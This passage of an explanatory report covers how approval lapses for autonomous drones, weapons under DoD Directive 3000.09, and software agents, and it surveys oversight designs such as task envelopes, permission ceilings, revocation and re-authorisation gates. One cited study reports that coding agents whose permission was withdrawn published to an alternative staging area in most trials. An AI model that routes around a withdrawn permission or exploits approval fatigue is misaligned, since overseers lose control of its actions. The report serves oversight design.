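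Vehicle regulators also depend heavily on information from manufacturers. Under the Commission's rules, the manufacturer documents when a vehicle will ask a remote operator for support and what happens if the request fails. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then uses targeted spot checks and tests to verify that the vehicle matches the documents. A drone auditor can similarly list every situation in which the company says a drone will ask for approval, cause some of them, and check whether the request appears.

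A more basic weakness of logs written by the audited system is that the software may write a false entry or fail to record an event. UNECE's rules require protection against manipulation, such as erasing data. One common method is to include in each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing or deleting an old entry breaks the sequence. Somebody outside the company has to hold regular copies of the latest code, or the company could rewrite the entries and recalculate all the codes. Even then, this method can only expose tampering that happens after an entry is written.

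The auditor therefore needs at least one record that the drone's software didn't produce. The radio network's log can show when the link was down, the battery charger can show that a flight took place, and a separate tracker can show where the drone went. If the drone's log records it hovering at 10:31 but the tracker shows it beside pylon 11, the auditor should trust neither record until someone explains the difference.

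## Weapons: stopping the engagement or going back to the operator

A weapon that resumes without authority may kill someone its commander never meant to attack. The main US rule on this is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public edition is from 2023. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended, the directive requires it to end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing.

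The requirement to stop or go back to the operator applies to armed drones and vehicles, and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### From a time limit to limits on time and place

The first edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a narrower version of the clause:

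| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to them | End the engagement, or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons behave this way | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
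| Lost communications | A rule for some weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate rule |

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to attack mobile radars inside a marked box for the next 40 minutes. After 20 minutes it finds a radar on a lorry 5 km away, driving directly away from it at 40 km/h. The lorry is 1 km from the edge of the box and will leave it in a minute and a half, but the munition flies at 100 km/h and would need five minutes to catch it. The 2012 clause would let the munition follow the lorry out of the box, because it would still finish with 15 minutes to spare, but the 2023 clause would require it to stop the engagement or go back to the operator.

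Both editions require the weapon to complete the engagement in time, not just start it. If the lorry were parked 5 km away, the munition would need three minutes to reach it, so it would have to begin its attack by minute 37.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" is small but useful. Read literally, the 2012 wording would allow a weapon to send the operator a question and attack without waiting for the answer. Under the 2023 wording, an unanswered question can't count as permission.

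"Additional operator input" could mean a decision to carry on, but it could also mean information, such as a corrected position or an answer to the question "Is this a radar?" The remote agent in Austin answered a similar question about a school bus, and that answer let the car proceed.

The clause lacks details that a testable requirement would need. It sets no deadline for breaking off, no limit on how old the information shown to the operator can be, and no period for which the new input is valid. The directive defines an operator only as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so it doesn't settle whether the operator may extend a limit that the commander set. The clause also doesn't specify what a weapon should do after ending an engagement. A loitering munition that breaks off is still in the air with a warhead and limited fuel or battery power, so it needs a fallback state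 as much as a civilian drone does.

### Lost contact in the two editions

The 2012 rule on lost communications applied to *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was aboard an uncrewed platform and its communications failed or deteriorated, it was not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. If an operator selected one tank and the link then dropped, the drone could still attack that tank but couldn't choose another. The rule didn't withdraw the operator's approval when the link dropped, so the drone could act on an approval that was out of date, for example if the tank had since driven into a village.

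The 2023 edition has no such rule and mentions communications degradation and jamming only in its definition of a failure, among many other possible causes. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks. In 2012, a weapon that fell outside the rule could still go ahead with approval from senior officials. Under the 2023 edition, a drone that begins choosing its own targets when its link fails generally needs senior approval too, because it has an autonomous mode. But designers and testers no longer have an explicit rule to check and must work it out from the definitions.

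### Judgement without a yes to every attack

Neither edition requires a person to approve every engagement. The 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

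The commander can make this judgement before launch by choosing the type of target, the area and the time limit. In the terms used for the inspection drones, the commander approves a mission instead of single actions. Permission for a semi-autonomous weapon has to be narrower. The operator must select an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not just a model of tank.

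Some former Pentagon officials therefore reject the phrase "human in the loop", which suggests that somebody approves each shot. A good argument for their view is that an operator who has two seconds to press a button may exercise less judgement than a commander who spent an hour studying the area and deciding where the weapon could safely operate. But the commander judged the area as it looked at the time, so the hour of study doesn't protect a convoy of refugees that enters it ten minutes after launch. The stop-or-ask clause protects them only if the constraints cover the presence of civilians and the weapon can detect them.

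The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may be moving further from human approval of each action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision envisages a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. It suggests that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

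A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement and the doctrine could both be accurate, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present.

If people only monitored attacks instead of initiating each one, an attack would go ahead when nobody responded. The stop-or-ask clause limits this, because a weapon that can no longer keep to its constraints must stop unless the operator responds. The clause would therefore become more important if the doctrine's prediction came true.

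### When a modified weapon needs a new review

Approval of the weapon itself can also lapse. Under the 2023 edition, most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

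A modified version needs a new review at both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

Deciding which changes are substantial is difficult. The directive also requires tests to confirm that people can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. Suppose a team retrains a weapon's target recognition every week. Each change may look minor, but after a year the weapon may attack things that the senior officials never considered. The team should compare each version with the one the officials approved, as well as with the previous week's.

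The rule for modified versions doesn't clearly apply to an unmodified weapon when the conditions of the war change, for example when an enemy introduces a new kind of jamming. In such cases, the directive relies on monitoring to identify when a change in the environment calls for more testing.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials, each involved in a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

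Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300. Some were at an early stage, and the ten included tools for surveillance and decision-making as well as weapons. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules, so these answers don't show that anyone broke the directive. But a programme that plans no monitoring has no reliable way to tell when its approval is out of date. The group that helps to teach the principles may not be able to help much, because it had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

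### Testing the stop-or-ask clause

Before formal development, senior reviewers must verify that the design provides for stopping the engagement or going back to the operator. Their list of checks before fielding doesn't repeat this one, so at that stage they depend on test results to show that the finished weapon behaves as its designers intended.

The Pentagon has a separate manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101. The directive itself already offers testers a useful tool, the *state transition matrix*, which describes how a system can move from one operating state to another. The loitering munition might have four states: searching, attacking, waiting for input and returning. A simple matrix would look like this:

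| From | To | What should permit the change |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Attacking | A target of the approved kind that the munition can reach within the time and the box |
| Attacking | Waiting for input | The munition can no longer finish within its limits |
| Waiting for input | Attacking | A new answer from the operator |
| Waiting for input | Returning | No answer within a set time |
| Returning | Attacking | Nothing, unless the operator approves a new mission |

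Testers can then try to move the munition from waiting to attacking by every other means, such as restoring the link for a second, restarting the computer or sending an answer that the operator gave before the lapse. If any of these works, the clause has failed. A software update may also accidentally add a route between two states. Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system.

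The Pentagon's test office decides when such tests are necessary. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while a Senate bill would add to its duties.

### The revision that was due in September

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update within 90 days and a review of the policy every year afterwards. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September.

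No revised edition appears to have become public by mid-November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. We don't know whether the stop-or-ask clause is still in force. The 2023 edition is still the best public guide to US policy, but anyone relying on it for a contract or a test should ask the Pentagon whether it still applies.

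The memorandum doesn't mention the clause, and its general principles could support either keeping or weakening it. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that returns to its operator when it reaches its limits fits this principle well. But the memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. This passage seems aimed mainly at suppliers who might switch off their products. An official who wanted weaker limits could still cite it against a weapon that stops attacking when jammed, arguing that an enemy could disable such a weapon by jamming it.

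A revision could also change what the clause applies to. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. The CSIS paper goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system. The limits on time and area might then have to apply to a list of targets as well as to a munition in flight, so that a target chosen in the morning would drop off the list by evening unless a person checked it again.

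Congress may write some of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would codify the senior review. It would also require that operators can supervise weapons and end their attacks, that weapons keep records of how they selected targets, and that the Pentagon maintain a database of failures and near misses. The records would help an investigator determine whether a weapon had exceeded its permission. However, similar 2026 bill text before Congress applies "to the maximum extent practicable", and requires supervision and a means of intervention only "when appropriate given system design". A designer could apparently avoid both requirements by building a weapon that can't receive messages after launch.

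The committee's bill had not become law by 17 November 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House had passed its own version, the Senate had not taken up the committee's bill since a procedural vote failed in July, and staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

### The negotiations in Geneva

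Governments have discussed similar limits in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In November 2026 a conference there agreed to two more years of work but did not settle whether the result will be legally binding.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit those that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends limits on duration, area and scale, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The limits on duration and area resemble the 2023 US clause, but the requirement to be able to intervene goes further, because the US directive permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after activation.

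The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, notes that a growing number of governments and campaign groups are calling for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. In 2023 the negotiators' expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. Later drafts have added the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Much like its American counterpart, this phrase leaves open whether a weapon that has lost contact must stop.

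Russia and the United States, among others, have argued that the existing law of war is sufficient. This position deserves more credit than it often gets, because the law already requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and military targets and to take precautions. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule determines when permission to attack ends, and it applies to every kind of weapon.

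The word "apparent" is the weak point. A pilot who sees children beside a military target has to judge whether the expected harm to them would be excessive, and break off the attack if it would. If an autonomous weapon has no sensor that can recognise children and nobody is watching its camera, it may never become apparent to anyone that the attack should stop. Limits on time and area help because they end the permission before the facts it was based on have had too long to change, whether or not anyone notices a change. Supporters of existing law could reply that a careful commander would set such limits anyway. The disagreement is then partly about whether to trust every commander to do so, and partly about whether the states most likely to ignore a new treaty would sign it.

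### If jamming makes a target safe

Oktenli considered the most serious military objection to any rule that ends a weapon's permission to attack when it loses contact, which is that an enemy can protect itself by jamming. An enemy could protect a radar, for example, by placing a jammer beside it. Jamming also makes remotely piloted drones useless, so the weapon would fail in the very conditions for which armies want autonomy.

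The 2023 directive doesn't contain such a rule. Under the stop-or-ask clause, an approved autonomous weapon may keep attacking without a link while it has time left and is still inside its area. The objection therefore applies to stricter rules, such as one that requires an operator to be able to intervene at all times, or Oktenli's proposal that a weapon should lose permission quickly and regain it slowly.

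Oktenli's reply was that the weapon can keep its other permissions. For the loitering munition, the division might look like this:

| Action | While contact is lost | What the enemy gains |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating and avoiding obstacles | Continues | Little |
| Searching, tracking and recording | Continues | Little, and the munition may locate the jammer |
| Returning to a safe area | Continues | The munition leaves |
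| Attacking a target that the operator has already selected | The commander decides before launch | Safety for that target, if the commander has ruled it out |
| Selecting and attacking a new target | Ends | Safety for new targets |

This preserves much of the munition's value. A jammer has to transmit, so a munition that can still search may be able to record the jammer's position and report it after leaving the jammed area. Another weapon can then attack the jammer. The commander could also give narrow permission in advance, with its own limits, to attack jammers of a known type inside the box. This would depend on the munition being able to tell a military jammer from a civilian transmitter.

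But the main objection still holds, because new targets are safe from this munition for as long as the jamming continues. Jamming that lasts for the munition's full 40 minutes in the air protects them completely. The protection can also last longer than the jamming. If it takes four minutes to restore the link, send a new picture and get the operator's decision, an enemy who jams for one minute in every five can keep the munition without permission the whole time.

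Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what happens if the weapon doesn't fire. When a munition is hunting for radars, wrongly holding fire usually means missing a target that somebody can attack later, while a wrong attack may kill a busload of people. When a ship's guns are defending it against incoming missiles, holding fire for even a few seconds could result in the ship being sunk, so losing contact with headquarters shouldn't stop the guns from firing. They also depend less on a distant link, because the people supervising them can be on board.

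The 2012 edition of the directive exempted supervised weapons from senior review when they defended a crewed base or the crewed platform that carried them. The 2023 edition extends the exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere else, and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An enemy could therefore jam the link between such a weapon and its supervisor. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement even when the weapon fails, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that the designer must provide a second way to intervene or make the weapon stop by itself. The directive doesn't state this outright, and a revised edition could usefully do so.

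The bill before Congress proposes a "fail-safe" mechanism that would enable manual control when systems are degraded, jammed or spoofed. This is sensible for a weapon with a crew aboard, but manual control of a distant drone depends on a communications link, so it can't be the fallback when jamming has cut that link.

Jamming can also undermine the limits that are supposed to replace the operator. An onboard timer keeps running without any signal, but a munition that relies on satellite navigation may no longer be able to determine whether it is inside its permitted area. If it is designed to keep using its last good position, it could drift over the boundary and continue attacking. A munition that can't establish its position should therefore be treated as unable to keep to its area limit, and should end the engagement.

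A single rule for every weapon that loses contact is hard to defend. It is more reasonable to require the commander to decide before launch which attacks, if any, may continue without a link, for how long and within what area, and to record the reasons. For the radar hunter, the commander might permit an attack on a radar that the operator selected less than five minutes earlier and prohibit all others. The enemy would still gain something by jamming, but the commander would have accepted that in advance.

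## Software agents: approvals that run out during a task

A loitering munition eventually runs out of fuel, but a software agent can keep working for as long as its login does. Suppose the drone company uses an agent that can read its files, change its records and send email. The agent holds permission in three forms:

- An *instruction* is what somebody asked for, such as "compile this month's inspection report and email it to the power company".
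- A *stored approval* is a saved answer to an earlier permission request, such as "always allow email to this customer".
- A *credential* is the digital key that the mail server or database checks, often a token that lasts for a fixed time.

These end for different reasons, so they rarely end together:

| Time | Event | Instruction | Stored approval | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The manager gives the agent the task | Current | In force since last month | Valid until 14:00 |
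| 14:00 | The token expires while the agent is sorting photographs, and the software renews it | Current | In force | Valid until 15:00 |
| 14:40 | The agent emails the report | Fulfilled | In force | Valid until 15:00 |
| Next day | The agent has no work | None | In force | Renewable |

The token expired halfway through the job, and its replacement stayed valid for 20 minutes after the job ended. The software renewed the token at 14:00 without anyone reconsidering whether the report should still go out, but in a log the renewal is easy to mistake for a fresh authorisation. The software would have renewed the token even if the power company had ended its contract at 13:30.

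*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains that a typical token carries a broad label such as "email.send", which doesn't specify the recipient, the purpose or when the task is complete. Shortening the token's lifetime and renewing it every five minutes would still let the agent email anyone. Some agents instead use a static key, which generally works until somebody withdraws it by hand.

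### Permissions that fit the task

The same review suggests replacing broad access with a *task envelope*, which lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, sets a time window and limits how far the agent may delegate the work. For the inspection report, the envelope might allow the agent to read this month's photographs, write one document and send one email to one address before 17:00. The review also suggests checkpoints for reauthorisation. Low-risk reading could continue under a narrow token, while external messages, payments and deletions would go back to the task's owner.

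These suggestions come from reading 89 sources and have not been tested. The hard part is probably writing the envelope. A manager who types "sort out these support tickets" hasn't listed the operations or recipients the envelope should cover, and if the agent fills in the list itself, it is helping to set its own limits.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* focuses on the last step of a task. When one service holds the approval and another holds the data, the approval service issues a reservation that expires, works only once and covers one exact change. The data service uses up the reservation as part of saving the change.

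Machine-checked proofs establish that each reservation works only once and only for its exact change. The paper also reports trials in which coding agents, whose instructions stated the authorisation rule, took bug fixes from editing to publication. After permission for the protected destination disappeared without notice, the agents published to a separately authorised staging area in 11 of 12 cases, a small sample. They stayed within their permissions, but a manager who had just withdrawn one permission might have preferred the agent to stop and ask.

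### When the agent changes during the task

A task envelope can still be in force after the agent using it has changed. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes that the user set a *ceiling* at the start, along with a list of changes to the agent that leave the permission valid, such as routine updates to its memory. The ceiling is the largest set of effects the agent may ever have under that permission.

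If *B* is the ceiling and the software proposes some new set of permitted effects, the agent actually receives

*P* = *P*<sub>proposed</sub> ∩ *B*,

which means only the effects that are in both sets. The permitted set may shrink at any time. It may grow if the agent meets conditions that the user set in advance, such as passing tests, but no amount of good performance can raise the ceiling. Only the user can do that, with a new grant.

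The list of survivable changes works separately. If the agent switches to a different model and model changes aren't on the list, its permission is suspended even if its next action is well below the ceiling. The paper groups the relevant changes into six classes:

- the model, instructions or memory that control the agent
- its tools and access
- the other agents it delegates to
- the phase of the task
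- outside content that has become a lasting influence on its behaviour
- the safeguards around it

The phase of the task is easy to overlook because the agent may be the same in each phase. A coding agent that moves from testing a change on one computer to publishing it has the same model, memory and tools, but its next mistake could affect customers.

The paper proves that no effect can exceed the ceiling, provided that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and correctly judges everything the action might do. The proof applies to a formal model, and nobody has measured how the model performs in use. The most useful measurement would be how often harmless changes suspend a permission. With a strict list of changes that trigger suspension, an agent that updates its memory after every conversation could need reapproval dozens of times a day, while a loose list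 would let important changes through.

### Checking authority when the action takes effect

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) numbers a software agent's periods of authority, much as the drone requirement does. The number goes up only when the agent's authority changes, and a checkpoint rejects any action that carries an old number.

Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent whose supporting evidence came from normal markets:

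1. In normal conditions the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under authority number 1.
2. The market then entered a state that the evidence didn't cover. The evidence was still genuine, but it no longer applied. The limit fell to $1,000, the agent could only propose simulated trades for a person to approve, and the number became 2.
3. When the normal market returned, so did the earlier authority, under number 3.

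In a related test, the checkpoint rejected an order authorised under number 1 after the number had changed to 2, and the order never reached the broker. Changing the dashboard's colour theme did not change the number, so existing approvals remained valid.

The prototype regained full authority under a policy somebody had set beforehand, without a new human decision. This is automatic recovery, with the same strengths and weaknesses as letting a drone regain permission when its position error shrinks. The evidence comes from 48 scenario tests of one prototype in one domain, with a simulated broker. The test presented the old order directly to the checkpoint, so it doesn't show what would happen if a real broker had accepted the order just before the number changed.

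*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tests a similar check while agents recover from errors, when they may repeat old steps or find a way around them. The tests covered seven conditions, including revocation, expiry, a change of policy and an outage of the authorisation service. A system that checked again at each sensitive operation rejected all 112 operations based on outdated authority, while one that relied on its original check rejected none.

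The design nearly guarantees that contrast, since the first system never checked again. The second system also didn't block legitimate work, which is more informative. It completed all 16 recoveries in which the authority was still valid and all 16 in which it first had to refresh outdated information. These were scripted tests on local machines, though the design worked across four kinds of task.

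Withdrawing permission is harder when a task has spread. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that one task can create scheduled jobs, credentials for other agents and subtasks on other computers, so stopping the original program may leave the rest running. The paper proposes numbering the permission at the root of the task. Once a protected service has registered the withdrawal, it must refuse everything that depends on the old number. A request that another provider accepted earlier may still go through.

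### Approval followed by a second evaluation

In *Faramesh*, the gate evaluates an action again after a person approves it, and the resulting permit can be valid for a limited time. If the agent doesn't use the permit before it expires, the gate must evaluate the action once more. Revoking a permit blocks later uses but can't reverse a completed action.

The developer tested their own software on a single workstation. When 500 copies of a request were waiting for one approval, all 500 received the same answer, 95% of them within 8.4 milliseconds. None of 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy succeeded. These tests measured the software's speed and consistency, not whether anyone approved the right things.

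A gate also needs to distinguish between reasons for not proceeding. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes test cases in which each reason calls for a different response. If somebody has revoked the permission, the gate must deny the action. If a required fact is missing but may arrive, the gate must hold the action, with a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. If the agent lacks authority but somebody can grant it, the gate must refer the action to that person. The original action stays blocked, and a later approval starts a new evaluation. Without these distinctions, a user might get an approval request when the agent only needed to wait for a file.

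### How often people accept permission requests

All these designs depend on somebody considering the request. The clearest published figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* came out in March 2026, Claude Code by default showed a request, called a permission prompt, before every file change and every command. A plan describes work that the agent proposes to do.

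| Published in 2026 | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Permission prompts that users approved | 93% |
| August | Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| August | Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| August | Disguised dangerous commands that human testers caught | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| August | The same commands that an automatic classifier blocked | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

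Flowhat Blog's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) attributes the March figure to Anthropic. The 97% comes from Anthropic's own *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and the software company Hyrax reported the other three figures. The rise from 93% to 97% isn't necessarily a trend, because the people who still saw prompts in August may have differed from those in March. As with the drug alerts, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless.

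The test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The hospital studies of drug alerts had no such comparison. Other things also change during a long session, such as the difficulty of the work, but the drop fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

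Before auto mode, users could avoid permission prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, or by turning off every prompt. Auto mode is a third option, a broad standing approval under which software checks actions before they run and decides whether to allow them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported in March that it was available on Team plans and required an administrator's approval. In August Anthropic changed it from an optional preview to the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface or other companies' cloud services.

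Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode delivered about 25% more code changes, but keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. The safety comparison covers only dangerous commands, which are one part of the problem of lapsed authority. A classifier that detects an attempt to delete a database may miss a harmless-looking edit that the user no longer wants.

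Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex, though rejecting a plan may just be the normal way to ask for a different approach. Even so, one well-described request covering several related actions seems more likely to get careful attention than ten separate ones.

### What public guidance requires

The most direct public guidance in the US is still at an early stage. On 5 February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST is asking companies and government bodies how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It proposes a demonstration with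 commercially available technology that would lead to a practical guide, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Shaping the future of AI security*.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors. NIST has since released a summary of the responses and still invites comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper is a draft consultation with no binding force, so it sets neither an expiry period nor a duty to re-approve.

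Binding rules cover only related problems. NIST's control CA-6 requires US federal agencies to reauthorise whole systems periodically, but an agency could comply while a software agent inside the system acted on a month-old instruction. The EU AI Act's articles on logging and oversight don't require a new human decision after authority lapses. European payment law comes closest, because changing the amount or payee invalidates the approval, but it applies only to payments.

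Voluntary advice goes further. Shajari cites guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit, on an agent that gets approval for a purchase and still relies on it after the user's spending limit has fallen. OWASP recommends authorising each action again and limiting permissions by task and time. These checks can be automatic, so a person need not approve every step. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, also describes signals that could reduce an agent's access or trigger a new policy check when circumstances change.

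### Ten records, with six changed

Suppose the drone company moves an inspection from Thursday to Friday. At 15:00 on Monday, the manager approves changing the date in ten landowners' records, to be finished by 18:00. Saving a record also emails the landowner the new date. The agent completes six records and has just submitted the seventh when its server fails. The server restarts at 09:00 on Tuesday, and the agent's credential renews successfully.

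| Part of the task | What the agent can check by itself | What it must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 to 6 | Whether the saved dates match its log | Nothing, unless they don't match |
| Record 7 | Whether the new date and the email went through | Approval to make the change if it didn't go through, or what to do if the result is unclear |
| Records 8 to 10 | Whether anybody edited them overnight | A new approval, because the old one ended at 18:00 |
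| The agent | Whether its model, memory or tools changed overnight | Whether it may still do this work, if the permission didn't allow for that change |

The seventh record needs the most care because its date may have been changed without an entry in the agent's log. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests a similar interruption in a program moving customer data in a real database. The test stopped the program five times at each of three points, and a new process then decided whether the work could continue. The new process allowed the work to continue all five times when the program had saved the change and recorded the step as complete. It never did so when the program had stopped before saving the change, or after saving it but before recording the step, which is the state the seventh record may be in.

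Checking the record may not settle whether the original request went through. *Permission to Retry* (2026), a study with 336 simulated histories, includes cases in which a check finds no change and the request then completes late. If the agent had already tried again, the landowner would receive two emails. A common protection is to give each request a unique number so that the receiving service ignores repeats. But a service may keep those numbers for only a limited time, and the study includes cases in which they have expired. A retry the next morning can therefore be riskier than one a minute after the failure.

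*ZeroGate* (2026) stops a program after the gate admits an action but before the program sends it. The gate won't admit the action again, so the program can't use the same permission twice when the result is uncertain. The program can still send the saved request while the permission is valid. The experiment doesn't establish recovery after the permission expires, which would require an explicit renewal and a comparison of the records. The drone company's overnight interruption is this unsolved case, so a person should be involved.

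The agent should establish what happened to record 7 and reread records 8 to 10. It can then send the manager one request that lists the six completed changes, the result for record 7, the remaining records and anything new. If the landowner in record 9 wrote overnight that Friday is impossible, the manager can approve the changes to records 8 and 10, with approval lasting until 10:00, and deal with record 9 by phone. As with the drones, the approval should cover only the details shown on the screen.

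If Monday's approval had run until Wednesday, the interruption alone wouldn't have ended it. The agent could finish records 8 to 10 without asking again, as long as neither the records nor the agent had changed. Asking anyway would add another prompt of the kind that people approve without reading.

### Work that cannot be undone

Six landowners already have an email about Friday. If the manager decides on Tuesday to return to Thursday, the agent can change the dates back, but it can't recall the emails. Sending corrections would be a new action. Monday's approval covered a move from Thursday to Friday, so it wouldn't authorise the reverse even if it were still in force.

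Stopping partway can also cause problems. If the inspection needs access to all ten properties on the same day, leaving six landowners expecting Friday and four expecting Thursday may be worse than finishing or never starting. The original approval should specify what to do with a half-finished job. For this task it might be: "Finish the record you have started, including its email, and start no others. Then report which date each landowner has."

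The agent could reduce the damage from an interruption by saving all ten new dates as drafts, checking them, and asking the manager once before sending any email. An interruption while drafting would then do almost no harm. An interruption while sending would still leave some landowners with the new date and others without it, but the manager would have approved the complete list shortly before.

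A different agent may take over on Tuesday. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* includes a case in which a replacement arrives after somebody has revoked the first agent's permission. The replacement must get its own permission before acting, and it must still be able to see the commitments the first agent made. Here, the new agent would need to see that six landowners, and perhaps a seventh, are expecting a drone on Friday. If the manager doesn't let it continue, somebody at the company still has to tell the landowners the correct date.
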